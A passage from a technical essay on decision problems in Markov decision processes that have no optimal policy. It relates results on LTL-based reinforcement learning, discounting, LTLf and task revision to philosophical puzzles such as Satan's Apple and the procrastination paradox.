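For example, suppose the smallest non-zero probability is 0.01 and the gap is 0.02. Both conditions hold from stage 7 on, where 2^(−7) is about 0.0078. The probability that stage 7 or any later one fails is at most 1/128 + 1/256 + … = 1/64.

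This is generally stronger than convergence of the values, which allows policies to get ever closer to the optimum without reaching it. The two are equivalent, though, for an algorithm that returns only deterministic memoryless policies. In a finite process, these policies have finitely many values, so a sequence of those values that converges to the best one must eventually equal it. The argument can fail in an infinite process, such as the stopping example, where there may be no gap between the best value and the others.

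The agent cannot know that it has reached the final stage. If it could always tell after finitely many samples, it would have the guarantee that Yang and colleagues proved impossible. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that someone who knew the relevant parameters could predict the stage, and they give a lower bound on the gap for this purpose. For a process with 10 states, 2 actions and transition probabilities in whole hundredths, the bound is only about 10^(−98), which corresponds to stage 326.

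The number of simulations in each stage is also chosen for the worst case. The algorithm starts every run at the initial state, so a run has to reach a transition before the algorithm can observe it. The proof assumes only that one run shows a given transition with probability at least (μp/A)^S, where μ is the rate at which the agent tries random actions. With 10 states, 2 actions, μ = 0.1 and p = 0.01, this bound is about 10^(−33).

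In practice, good policies appeared much sooner. Palasamudram and colleagues ran a version with practical adjustments ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks. The median stage at which the learned policy's success probability reached its final level was stage 2. At least one of these results is weak evidence of learning, because the highest probability of reaching the target on the Zeroconf benchmark is 0, so every policy is optimal.

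The algorithm also computes lower and upper bounds on the value, but these took much longer to converge than the policy took to become optimal. On the dining-philosophers benchmark, where the value is 1, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the bounds began to converge only around stage 16. The researchers could recognise the optimal policy at stage 2 because they knew the true value. A learner has only the bounds, which depend on its guess about the smallest probability. If it mistakes a set of states with a rare exit for one it cannot leave, it sets their value to 0, although the exit may lead to the target.

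## How to choose when no policy is best

If no optimal policy exists, an agent cannot follow an instruction to use an optimal policy or the lowest-cost optimal policy. By the usual convention, the lowest cost over an empty set is +∞, so a program may report an infinite cost even when every policy has a low cost.

Statements about every optimal policy are more misleading, because they are all true when no optimal policy exists. In the stopping example, it is true both that every optimal policy stops by stage 3 and that every optimal policy waits for at least a million stages. A proof that every optimal policy is safe therefore gives no information about the policy the agent uses, unless someone has also proved that an optimal policy exists.

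The value and the ε-optimal policies are still well defined when no policy is optimal, and we can draw specific conclusions about them. In the stopping example, every policy within 0.01 of the value stops with probability at least 0.99. It stops at stage 1 with probability at most 0.02, because stopping there loses half the value.

The agent can also choose the policy with the lowest expected cost among those whose probability of satisfying the formula is within 0.01 of the value. If each stage has a cost of 1, that policy stops at stage 6 with probability 0.28 and at stage 7 with probability 0.72, so its expected cost is 6.72. This cost grows without limit as the tolerance shrinks to 0.

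Philosophers who study obligation have met the same problem. In *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation*, Muñoz describes a dial that can be set to any number from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 or 1 is disastrous, and between them a higher setting is always better. No setting is best, so the instruction to pick the best one gives no guidance, not even to avoid 0 and 1.

One might instead require the agent to do whatever all sufficiently good policies do. In the stopping example, restricted to deterministic policies, every policy at least as good as "stop at stage 1" stops at some stage, so the agent must stop. No policy at least as good as "stop at stage 8" stops at stage 7, so the agent must not stop at stage 7, and the same argument rules out every other stage. The agent can meet any finite number of these requirements together, but not all of them. Muñoz quotes Christoph Fehige,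 who holds that no account of cases without a best option is flawless.

### Accepting a good enough option

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock asked when one should drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves for ever (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). Every date has a better one after it, so someone who waits for the best date never drinks the wine.

Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, calls cases where no option is best "Ever Better Situations". In his example, a genie grants any level of well-being that you name. He reports that many philosophers, including Pollock and Michael Slote, find it obvious that you may rationally name some arbitrarily high level. The case for this view is that an agent that turns down every option because a later one is better ends up with the one outcome that is worse than all of them.

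Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, states a rule of this kind. If a best act exists, the agent must choose one. If none exists but the expected utilities have a least upper bound, the agent may choose any act within 1/10^n of a unit of that bound, for some large n. If the utilities have no upper bound, it may choose any act worth at least 10^n units. For an agent that cares only about the probability of success, the bound always exists because a probability is never above 1. When no policy is best, such an agent may therefore choose any ε-optimal policy with ε = 10^(−n).

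The main objection is that the agent has no sufficient reason for its choice. The agent has a reason to prefer stage 8 to stage 7, because stage 8 is better. According to the objection, the agent may choose stage 7 only if something else counts against stage 8, and nothing seems to.

Tucker's own distinction suggests a reply. He uses "satisficer" only for someone who wants just a good enough amount, purely for its own sake, and he thinks there is currently no good argument for or against that attitude. Other people want as much as they can get but accept less because of some further consideration, such as a family tie or a duty not to violate someone's rights. Tucker counts the absence of a best option as one such consideration, so an agent can want the highest possible probability and still have grounds for accepting less.

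This explains why the agent may settle for a probability below 1, but it gives no reason to choose stage 7 over stage 8. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, compare the agent to Buridan's ass, which goes to one of two equally attractive bales of hay instead of starving. The comparison is only partly apt because the stages, unlike the bales, are not equally good. A better answer to the objection is that no agent could meet its demand for such a reason. An agent that needed a reason against stage 8 to choose stage 7 would also need a reason against stage 9 to choose stage 8, and so on.

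### When every choice is open to criticism

Some philosophers keep the demand even though they accept that nobody can meet it. According to Tucker, Roy Sorensen argued in 2006 that an agent with no best option is bound to choose irrationally. On this view, the agent does something wrong whatever it chooses.

One can argue for this from two norms that Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, considers very plausible. His subject is a god who must choose which world to create although every world could have been better, but the norms are general:

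- An agent with more than one option may not take the worst one.
- Removing some options does not make any of the remaining ones impermissible.

Suppose stopping at stage 7 is permissible when all stages are available. If only stages 7 and 8 remain, stopping at stage 7 should still be permissible, because removing options cannot make a permissible option impermissible. But it is now worse than stopping at stage 8, so it is impermissible. The same argument applies to every stage and every randomised policy, so nothing the agent can do is permissible.

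Anyone who defends choosing a good enough option has to reject one of the norms, and the natural one to reject is the norm about removing options. The agent was allowed to settle for stage 7 only because there was no best stage. Once stages 7 and 8 are the only options, there is a best one, so that reason no longer applies. This explains why the permissibility of stage 7 depends on which other stages are available, odd as that may seem.

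Another of Rubio's norms is that if an option is impermissible, so is any option that is worse whatever happens. A fixed tolerance satisfies this norm because it permits every policy above a certain success probability and none below it.

The main objection to the dilemma view is that it puts stopping at stage 1, stopping at stage 20 and never stopping in the same class, so an agent learns only that it will be at fault whatever it does. The usual reply is that some faults are worse than others. When utilities have no upper bound, Arntzenius and colleagues themselves suggest ranking choices as more or less rational instead of asking which are rational outright. In the stopping example, a natural measure of fault is the shortfall from the value, which is 0.5 for stopping at stage 1 and less than one in a million for stopping at stage 20.

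With this reply, the two positions recommend much the same behaviour in the stopping example, but they disagree about whether an agent that stops at stage 20 has done anything wrong. From the same idea, the forum post *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality* draws the more practical lesson that anyone who assumes a perfectly rational agent should first prove that the class of problems allows one. The existence theorem for finite processes is one such proof.

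### Binding oneself to a plan

In the stopping example, an agent may have to choose when to stop at the start, or it may decide at each stage whether to stop. *Infinity in ethics* (Vallentyne and Rubio, 2019) makes the same distinction between a single choice among infinitely many options and an infinite sequence of choices among finitely many.

Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate the difference with a puzzle called Satan's Apple, given here with the numbers from Meacham's version. Satan cuts an apple in half, then cuts the remaining half in half, and so on for ever. He offers Eve the pieces one by one, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden and loses 10 units of utility. The first n pieces give her a total of 1 − 2^(−n), the same numbers as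 in the stopping example, while taking every piece gives her 1 − 10 = −9.

At each offer, Eve does better to take the piece, whatever she does about the others, because it adds to her utility and a single piece never makes the difference between taking finitely many and infinitely many. If she has to choose a whole set of pieces at once, this reasoning does not require her to take them all, since many other sets are better. But Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece if she chooses piece by piece and believes that her present choice has no influence on later ones.

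To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve as the decision-maker with an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 knows that nothing he does will affect the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Each adviser's recommendation is good, but Eve is expelled if she follows them all.

Arntzenius and colleagues blame Eve's inability to commit, which they do not regard as a failure of rationality. If she could irrevocably bind herself at the start to take the first million pieces and no more, she would stay in the Garden. A plan she could revise would not help, because after the millionth piece she would have a good reason to take one more.

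Binding keeps Eve from the disaster of taking infinitely many pieces, but it does not give her a best plan. Committing to a million pieces is worse than committing to a million and one, so she still needs some way to choose a number.

The commitment also has to be extremely reliable. Suppose that after the millionth piece Eve has a one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each offer, independently of the others. There are infinitely many offers, so with probability 1 she gives in infinitely often. Arntzenius and colleagues credit this observation to Jamie Dreier. An agent in the stopping example needs much less self-control, because it has to carry out its decision only once. If it plans to stop at stage 7 but has an even chance of hesitating at each stage from then on, it still stops with probability 1, and a short delay does no harm.

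Meacham objects that an agent who can bind herself faces a different decision problem. If a theory leads Eve to disaster when she cannot bind herself, it is no defence that she would have done well if she could. He also describes a rule, "cohesive" decision theory, that avoids the disaster even when the agent cannot bind herself. She evaluates whole strategies by her initial beliefs and preferences, then follows the best one at each step, as she would have wanted to commit herself to do.

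In Satan's Apple no strategy is best, so this rule also needs a tolerance, such as the one Meacham adopts for standard decision theory. The defenders of binding can add that the cohesive agent has to act against her current judgement, because she refuses the million-and-first piece even though she knows that taking it would leave her better off. Meacham's rule gives better results over the whole sequence, while the rule that Arntzenius and colleagues defend gives a better answer to each question taken separately, and in infinite sequences an agent cannot always have both.

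### A charitable trust and a pile of roubles

Arntzenius and colleagues cite Landesman's 1995 article on when to end a charitable trust as a realistic variant of these puzzles. Suppose a trust's fund grows by 5 per cent a year and the cost of helping one person rises by 2 per cent. The number of people it can help then doubles about every 24 years. Whenever the trustees spend the money, they could have helped more people by waiting another year, but if they never spend it, they help nobody.

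In a second puzzle, which Barrett and Arntzenius published in 1999, the Bank of Russia charges a customer a million dollars for infinitely many offers, made between 12:00 and 1:00 at shorter and shorter intervals. Each time he accepts, he receives ten numbered roubles and burns the lowest-numbered one he has. After N acceptances he has 9N roubles. But if he accepts every offer, he has none at 1:00, because he burned each rouble at some point before then.

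In both cases the amounts have no upper bound, so no choice comes close to the best possible result. In the stopping example, the most an agent can still gain by waiting approaches zero the longer it waits, whereas the trustees always gain 2.9 per cent by waiting one more year and the bank's customer always gains nine roubles by accepting one more offer. The dilemma view has more force here, because making a larger choice does not reduce the fault, and "good enough" needs a standard from outside the problem. The customer has one, because he wants his million dollars back. If a dollar buys 90 roubles, he breaks even after ten million acceptances, which gives him a minimum but no reason to stop there.

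The two cases also need different kinds of commitment. A deed that ends the trust after 50 years only has to work once, because the trustees cannot spend the money again. The bank's customer has to refuse infinitely many later offers, and he loses everything if he accidentally accepts infinitely many.

Realistic details can give the trust a best date for spending after all. Suppose war or fraud has some chance of destroying the whole fund each year. If this chance is above 2.9 per cent, the expected number of people helped falls with every year of waiting, so the trustees should spend the money at once. If it is 2 per cent, the expected number still grows for ever. After 100 years it is 2.4 times its starting value, although the probability that the fund has survived is only 0.13. Trustees who wanted to maximise the probability of helping someone would spend the money immediately.

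### Choosing ε

An agent that accepts a good enough policy has to decide how good is enough. With a tolerance of 0.01, the agent in the stopping example stops at stage 7. It could instead assign a cost c to each stage and maximise

1 − 2^(−n) − cn.

Going from stage n to stage n + 1 raises the probability by 2^(−(n+1)) and incurs a penalty of c. With c = 0.01, going from stage 5 to stage 6 gains 0.0156, which is more than the penalty. Going on to stage 7 gains only 0.0078, so the agent stops at stage 6.

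The cost gives the agent a best policy, but for a different objective. The probability of success is still higher at stage 7 than at stage 6, and higher again at stage 8. If waiting uses up time or fuel, the new objective may describe what the designer wanted more accurately than the old one. Otherwise, the cost is as arbitrary as the tolerance. Every stage n is optimal for any cost c from 2^(−(n+1)) to 2^(−n), so a designer who likes stage 20 can choose a cost that yields it. Discounting late successes has a similar effect.

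In the stopping example, the choice between a cost and a tolerance makes little difference, because a cost of c per stage leaves the agent with a risk of failure between c and 2c. The difference can be larger when the risk falls more slowly. If stopping at stage n succeeds with probability 1 − 1/n, a tolerance of 0.01 leads the agent to stop at stage 100. With a cost of 0.01 per stage, it stops at stage 10, where its risk of failure is 10 per cent, because going on to stage 11 would reduce that risk by only 1/110, which is less than the cost.

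The literature on ordinary search contains the same distinction. *We Are Optimizers* discusses Slote's example of someone selling a house. An instrumental satisficer accepts a good price because further searching would waste time that has other uses. A genuine satisficer accepts it even if the time saved has no further purpose. Charging a cost per stage makes the agent an instrumental satisficer, which is an optimiser that takes more costs into account. *The Predicament of Choice* (2017) points out that people with limited minds can err by choosing before they have considered enough options or by continuing to search after they have.

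A risk in the process itself has to be treated differently from a penalty that the designer adds. Suppose the agent's battery fails with probability 0.01 at each stage, and the agent fails the task if the battery fails. Stopping at stage n then succeeds with probability 0.99^n × (1 − 2^(−n)), which peaks at 0.927 at stage 6. The objective is still to maximise the probability of success, but an optimal policy now exists because the model includes a real risk. Before choosing a tolerance, a designer should therefore check whether the optimum is missing because the model leaves out such a risk.

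The accuracy of the model also limits how small a useful tolerance can be. If each estimated success probability may be wrong by 0.001, nobody can tell whether stopping at stage 11 is better than stopping at stage 10, because the calculated difference is only about 0.0005.

### How an agent can postpone for ever

An agent that chooses a tolerance and then reconsiders at every stage may still never stop. At stage 7 it compares stopping now, which succeeds with probability 0.9922, with stopping at stage 8, which succeeds with probability 0.9961. It prefers stage 8 and continues. At stage 8 it prefers stage 9 for the same reason. Each comparison is correct, but each time the agent wrongly predicts that it will stop at the next stage.

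Better foresight does not solve the problem. Suppose that at each stage the agent correctly predicts what it would do later and chooses the better action given that prediction. It then stops at a stage exactly when it would not stop at any later one. If it never stopped, it would do better to stop at once. If it stopped at stage n, it would have to predict that it would continue at every later stage if it got there. But at stage n + 1, an agent that expected to continue for ever would stop. So no deterministic agent can choose in this way at every stage. Randomising does not help either, because a randomised policy that met this condition at every stage would have to succeed with probability 1, which no policy does.

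An agent can postpone an action forever even when waiting brings no advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky described such a case in 2013 as the "procrastination paradox", and Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares took it up in 2014. An agent wants a button to be pressed at some time, and at each step it can press the button or leave it to its later self. If it is convinced that its later self will make sure the button gets pressed, it has no need to press it now. The later self reasons the same way about its own successor, so the button is never pressed. The best policy is to press the button. The agent's mistake is its conviction, which is supported only by the same conviction at the next step. An agent in the wait-or-go process could make the same mistake.

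Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a similar case. Fred has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects the result, so he is indifferent on each occasion and says "0" every time. In temporal logic, his objective is GF one, and he could satisfy it with certainty by always saying "1". Arntzenius and colleagues judge Fred irrational if he could have formed an intention at the start that made success more likely but didn't. If he lacked that ability, they find none of his decisions irrational. Fred loses the prize either way, so a designer should not rely on an agent that chooses rationally at each step.

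Pollock (2005), in *Plans And Decisions*, proposes treating decision-making as a process that never terminates and has no precise target, instead of a search for an optimal plan. This suits an agent that can act on its current plan while it looks for improvements. In the stopping example, though, the plan is a single act. An agent that replaces "stop at stage 7" with "stop at stage 8" when stage 7 arrives, and keeps postponing in the same way, never stops.

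### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to fix the stopping stage in advance and not reconsider it. For Fred, a deadline that restarts after each "1" would work, such as saying "1" at least once in every ten answers. A deadline can be wasteful when chance determines how long a task takes. In the earlier detour example, giving up after a few failed attempts lowers the probability of success.

Another remedy is to let the agent lose at most ε of the value over the whole run and divide that allowance among the steps, for example ε/2 at the first, ε/4 at the second, ε/8 at the third and so on. Policies for repeated games use such allowances to control infinitely many small risks. Used alone, the method fails in the stopping example. Stopping at stage n loses 2^(−n), but with ε = 0.01 the allowance for that stage is only 0.01 × 2^(−n). The agent is therefore never allowed to stop, and it fails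 by continuing for ever, even though it never exceeds its allowance.

Changing how the budget is shared between stages can allow the agent to stop. If unused shares carry over, the agent has accumulated about 0.0099 by stage 7, which covers the 0.0078 it would lose by stopping then. If the shares shrink in proportion to 1/n² and nothing carries over, stage 16 is the first at which the agent's share covers the loss. But neither change requires the agent to stop, and it can still continue for ever without losing anything.

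The third remedy, a required measure of progress, addresses this. The designer attaches a whole number to the agent's situation, and every delay has to reduce it. Since the number cannot go below 0, the agent eventually has to act. In a finite process with a visible state, the distance to the goal along value-preserving actions can serve as this number, even though chance may keep it from falling at some steps. An agent on the detour can therefore keep trying without a deadline.

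The stopping example provides no such measure, so the designer has to supply the starting number. That number determines the stopping stage, and therefore ε.

Limits on loss and measures of progress correspond to the two parts of the Dubins–Savage test. A budget limits how much value the agent can give up, and a measure of progress that makes the agent act with probability 1 stops it from keeping value for ever without using it. With only a measure of progress, the agent might stop at stage 1 and lose half the value, but with both it comes within ε of the value.

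The measure can still let the agent revise its plan a fixed number of times. Suppose the agent has two revisions and plans to stop at stage 7. It may use one revision at stage 7 to choose stage 20, and the other at stage 20 to choose stage 50, where it has to stop. At every step, either the number of revisions left falls, or it stays the same and the number of stages left before the planned stop falls. The agent therefore stops eventually, however large the numbers it chooses. It must not be able to grant itself more revisions, because at stage 50 it would have the same reason to postpone stopping as it had at stage 7.

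## Changing the policies or the objective so that an optimum exists

A designer can change the set of allowed policies or the objective so that an optimal policy exists, instead of accepting an ε-optimal one. The new optimal policy may do badly on the original objective, so the designer should also check the probability that it satisfies the original formula.

### More policies, or fewer

Giving policies more memory is sometimes enough to make an optimum exist. The robot that has to stay in its room for one step and then leave needs one extra bit of memory, and the agent that has to visit g as rarely as possible needs to keep an unbounded count. But more memory does not help in the stopping example.

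Removing policies always works if finitely many remain, as when the agent may use only deterministic policies with at most m memory values in a finite process. How much the agent loses depends on the limit. The blind wait-or-commit process, where committing after n waits succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−n), shows the range:

| Policies allowed | Value | Attained? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, memoryless | 0 | yes |
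| Deterministic, 8 memory values | 0.992 | yes |
| Memoryless, committing with probability p ≥ 0.01 at each step | 0.980 | yes |
| Memoryless, any p | 1 | no |
| All policies | 1 | no |

A deterministic agent with m memory values can wait at most m − 1 times before it commits, so each extra value halves its risk of failure. The third class contains infinitely many policies, but it has an optimum because the success probability (1 − p)/(1 + p) is continuous on the closed interval from 0.01 to 1. In both restricted classes with a good optimum, the agent waits as long as the restriction allows, so whoever chooses the restriction is choosing how much risk of failure to accept.

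Dubins and Savage also allowed finitely additive lotteries. In an ordinary lottery over the stages, the probabilities of the individual stages add up to 1. A finitely additive lottery only has to satisfy the addition rule for finitely many disjoint sets, so it can give each stage probability 0 and the set of all stages probability 1. Suppose the agent in the stopping example draws its stage from such a lottery. For every N, the stage lies beyond N with probability 1, so the agent succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2^(−N). The success probability is therefore 1, and the lottery attains the value.

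No agent can carry out this lottery by ordinary sampling. A program that draws a stage by tossing coins outputs it after finitely many tosses, and the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to the probability that the program ever outputs a stage. If each stage has probability 0, the program never outputs one. Deciding at each stage whether to stop does not work either, because the agent's chance of stopping at stage n, given that it has not stopped before, would be 0 for every n. The agent would never stop and would therefore fail.

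### Discounting delay

In the stopping example, suppose n stages of delay multiply the reward for success by γ^n, with γ below 1. The agent then maximises

γ^n × (1 − 2^(−n)).

For γ = 0.9, the best stage is 3, where the agent succeeds with probability 0.875. For γ = 0.99, it is stage 6, with probability 0.984. The calculation is the same as for the battery that may fail at each stage, but here the designer chooses γ.

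In general, the agent stops at the first stage where its risk of failure is at most (1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2), which is close to 2(1 − γ) when γ is near 1. For every γ below 1, the agent therefore accepts some risk that it could have reduced by waiting.

In a finite process, a large enough γ can preserve the original optimum. In the earlier detour example, the direct route succeeds with probability 0.8. Each attempt at the detour gets through with probability 0.6, and the agent then succeeds with probability 0.9. If every step multiplies the reward by γ, the direct route is worth 0.8γ, and the value x of trying the detour until it works satisfies

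x = γ(0.6 × 0.9γ + 0.4x).

The detour is better when γ is above 0.8/0.86, or about 0.930. With γ = 0.9, the agent takes the direct route and gives up 0.1 of its success probability.

If each attempt at the detour succeeds with probability p, the agent needs a discount factor γ > 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1p). This threshold is 0.99925 for p = 0.006 and approaches 1 as p approaches 0. No γ below 1 is large enough for every positive p, so an agent that does not know p cannot be sure that its discount factor is large enough. Yang and colleagues' learnability limits arise from the same kind of rare transition.

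### Rewards for visiting infinitely often

A formula such as GF p needs repeated rewards, but an agent that just gets a reward at each visit to an accepting state may prefer frequent visits over guaranteed ones. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) addresses this with two discount factors on the product process. When the agent enters an accepting state, it receives a small reward u, and all later rewards are multiplied by 1 − u. At any other step, later rewards are multiplied by γ. The full method also counts accepting visits up to a limit K and can give smaller rewards for early ones, but a constant u is enough to show how it works.

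Let w be the cumulative discount, which starts at 1. An accepting visit gives reward uw and lowers w by the same amount, while any other step gives no reward and lowers w by (1 − γ)w. In a run with infinitely many accepting visits, w tends to 0, so the total reward is 1 minus the total amount by which the other steps lowered w. A run with only m accepting visits has a total reward of at most 1 − (1 − u)^m, which is at most mu. If u is small and 1 − γ is much smaller than u, the expected total reward is close to the satisfaction probability.

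Three expected numbers determine how close it is:

- C is the number of accepting visits before a run settles where it fails.
- D is the number of non-accepting steps before a run settles where it succeeds.
- N is the number of steps between accepting visits after that.

Taking the largest of each over all deterministic memoryless policies, the expected reward exceeds the satisfaction probability by at most uC and falls short of it by at most (1 − γ)(D + N/u). Let Δ be the gap in satisfaction probability between the best of these policies and the best non-optimal one. A policy that maximises the reward then also maximises the satisfaction probability if

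uC + (1 − γ)(D + N/u) < Δ.

Δ is positive in a finite process, so suitable values of u and γ exist. This agrees with Shao and Kwiatkowska's main theorem that some reward bound and discount factor always preserve the optimum.

Their explicit recommendation, u = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(CN + D), is less secure. It leaves out Δ, and it makes each of the two error bounds equal to 1, which is too large to separate any two policies. Suppose the formula is GF a and the agent has two options. One leads through ten a-states and then to a dead end. The other leads with probability 1/2 to a state where a holds forever, and otherwise to the dead end. Since C = 10, u = 0.1. Apart from a common factor γ for the opening step, the option that always fails earns 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65, and the option that succeeds half the time earns 0.5. The agent therefore chooses the option that always fails, but it would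 choose correctly if u were below 0.067.

To apply the formulas to an unknown process, Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest bounding C and D by S/p_min and N by S, where S is the number of states and p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability. These bounds can also be too small. For example, an agent that must win ten fair coin tosses in a row, starting again after each loss, needs 2,046 tosses on average, although the process has only 11 states and S/p_min is 22. A safe choice of parameters depends on rare transitions, on long sequences of transitions that must all succeed, and on Δ, and a learner may not know any of these.

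In their experiments, ordinary values were often good enough. On a small grid with a random gate, the algorithm found the optimal policy with u at most 0.1 and γ = 0.99. Lowering the bound on u to 0.01 or raising γ to 0.995 also worked, but the algorithm failed when they raised the bound to 0.5 or lowered γ to 0.9. They computed each learned policy's satisfaction probability exactly with the model checker PRISM, rather than estimating it from finite rollouts.

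Shao (2025) writes in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on LTL learning, that it is unclear how to choose the key parameters of earlier methods with optimality guarantees in practice. The coin-toss and dead-end examples suggest that the 2023 method has the same problem.

A long-run average reward does not discount delayed visits. But giving a reward of 1 for each accepting visit and taking the average would favour frequent visits. A policy with a 0.6 chance of visiting at every step would average 0.6, while one with a 0.9 chance of visiting at every tenth step would average only 0.09. Shao and Kwiatkowska cite a 2019 method by Hahn and colleagues that adds sink states to the product to obtain an average-reward problem with an optimality guarantee.

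A simple version shows why a sink helps. Each accepting visit leads to the sink with a small probability ζ, and the reward is 1 per step in the sink and 0 elsewhere. The expected average reward is then the probability of reaching the sink. A run that would otherwise make infinitely many accepting visits reaches the sink with probability 1, and one that would make only m visits reaches it with probability at most mζ. The condition on the parameters simplifies to ζC < Δ, but the designer still has to know C and Δ.

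Maximising expected average reward instead does not create an optimum in the stopping example. If the goal gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, a policy's expected average reward equals its success probability, which still has no maximum.

### Letting the agent end the run

Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) has the same operators as LTL but evaluates a formula on a finite run. *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (Wells, Kavraki and colleagues, 2020) counts the agent as successful if at least one finite prefix of its run satisfies the formula, so the agent can declare the task complete and stop.

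This suits a robot that has to build an object, but it changes the meaning of several formulas:

| Formula | What the agent has to do if it can end the run |
|---|---|
| F a | reach a |
| a U b | reach b, with a at every step before it |
| G ¬d | start in a state without d |
| GF p | reach p once |
| FG q | reach q once |

On a finite run, GF p and FG p both mean that p holds at the last step. GF p, for example, requires p to hold at or after every step, and no step follows the last one. An agent that can choose when to end the run therefore satisfies either formula by stopping at its first visit to p. It satisfies G ¬d by stopping immediately. These formulas thus no longer require the agent to keep serving a resource, settle down for good or stay safe for ever. A safety condition still constrains the agent when combined with a goal, since F goal ∧ G ¬d requires the agent to reach the goal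 without meeting d on the way.

Wells and colleagues give two ways to find the best policy for an LTLf formula in a finite process. One adds a "terminate" action that leads to a permanent final state, then translates the LTLf formula into an ordinary LTL formula that requires the agent to complete the task and then terminate. The other translates the LTLf formula directly into an automaton on finite runs, and it scaled better in their benchmarks.

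Finite runs do not guarantee an optimal policy. In the stopping example, F goal has the same meaning in LTLf as in LTL, so the agent is still more likely to succeed the later it stops. Runs in LTLf must end, but they can be arbitrarily long. A limit on length does give an optimum. If the agent has to stop by stage 10, its highest possible probability of success is 0.9990. LTLf does not remove the limits on learning either, because F h is one of the formulas that Yang and colleagues prove unlearnable without further assumptions.

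### When the best probability is too low

An optimal policy is not useful if its probability of satisfying the formula is 0 or unacceptably low. A designer can then let the agent deviate from the task with a penalty.

Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, in *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off*, describe a robot that has to carry dishes from the common room to the kitchen without breaking them or entering the bedroom. The direct way succeeds with probability 0.6, and otherwise the dishes break. The way through the bedroom is certain to reach the kitchen but violates the formula. Their method has four steps:

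1. Translate the formula into a deterministic automaton that accepts as soon as the robot has completed the task. The method covers only co-safe formulas, for which a finite run is enough to confirm success.
2. Ask the user to price substitutions. In the example, counting the bedroom as the common room costs 1, and counting another room as the kitchen costs 10. All other substitutions are too expensive to use.
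3. Build a product process in which the agent chooses a movement and also, for each place it may arrive in, the label that the automaton reads. The agent pays the price if this label differs from the true one.
4. Compute the best combinations of high acceptance probability and low expected cost. The user picks one, and a linear program finds a policy that achieves it.

The robot succeeds with probability 0.6 at cost 0, or with probability 1 at cost 1 if it goes through the bedroom. It can achieve the combinations in between by choosing its route at random. With a fair coin, its expected cost is 0.5 and its success probability is 0.8.

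They also tested the method on a simulated robot in four rooms, modelled with 101 states. The robot had to visit three regions in order while avoiding obstacles, and the user set penalties of 1, 2 and 3 for skipping the first, second and third regions.

| Expected cost | Probability of completing the revised task | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | tries to visit all three regions |
| 1.9 | 0.88 | skips the second region, which is the hardest to reach |
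| 4.0 | 0.99 | ends the task when a collision becomes likely |
| 5.7 | 1 | stays where it started |

In 1,000 simulations, the success rates were within 2 per cent of the calculated rates. The cost of skipping all three regions should be 6, so the reported 5.7 may be approximate.

The probabilities in the table are not directly comparable, because each refers to a different revision of the task. The robot in the last row reaches probability 1 by doing none of the original work. If the user sets the penalty for skipping too low, the method will recommend doing nothing, and this will not be apparent from the high probability.

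The number of actions in the product can grow exponentially with the number of allowed substitutions. In the case study, the product had 3,257 state–action pairs and took 13 seconds to build. Computing the trade-off then took less than two seconds.

### Endless tasks that the agent cannot complete

Revising a task that continues for ever is harder. Guo and Zavlanos (2017), in *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints*, start from tasks that can succeed and minimise cost subject to a limit on the probability of failure. In one example, a robot has to reach a base and stay there, and a cell on the short route contains an obstacle with probability 0.9. The expected cost is about 12.6 if the user allows a failure probability of 0.4, and about 33.7 if the user allows none.

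When the product has no accepting end component, every policy fails with probability 1. For this case, Guo and Zavlanos minimise how often the robot enters states that violate the task, and plan how it can recover and continue afterwards.

In *Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (2020), Cai, Xiao and colleagues report that the method of Guo and Zavlanos returns no solution for some infeasible tasks. That method needs at least a set of states among which the robot can keep moving and meet the acceptance condition, even if random transitions may eventually force it out. Cai and colleagues instead let the agent choose the label that the automaton reads, as Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska do, and penalise any difference from the true label. The agent can then always steer the automaton round an accepting cycle, so the relaxed product always has an accepting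 end component.

In one simulation, a robot has to collect items and deliver them to three upload stations again and again while avoiding obstacles. The second station may be absent or surrounded by obstacles. When the station is present with probability 0.3 and each surrounding obstacle with probability 0.2, the robot still tries to visit it. When the obstacles have probability 0.8 or are certain to be there, it skips the station and continues with the other two. Finding a policy took 0.15 seconds on average. In a simulated office with two of six rooms closed, a robot that has to serve every room keeps visiting the four open rooms.

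The method requires a probability of 0.9 for meeting the acceptance condition. When the task is impossible, this requirement applies only to the relaxed task, and the probability of completing the original task is still 0.

Cai and colleagues multiply the cost of each action by e^(βv), where v is the violation at that step, and use β = 100. A large β makes the agent prioritise reducing the largest violation at any single step, rather than the average violation as they claim. If every action costs 1 before the multiplication, one step with violation 2 costs e^200, while five steps with violation 1 cost 5e^100 in total. The agent therefore prefers the five steps, although their total violation is 5 instead of 2, and a larger β strengthens this preference.

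Minimising the average violation per step can also leave the agent without an optimal policy. Suppose the task is GF a ∧ GF b and b is unreachable. Every policy satisfies this task with probability 0, so every policy is optimal in the original problem. In the relaxed problem, the agent has to count some other state as b infinitely often, at a violation of 1 each time. As with the rare visits to g, it can always lower its average by waiting longer between these violations, and no finite-memory policy reaches the infimum of 0.

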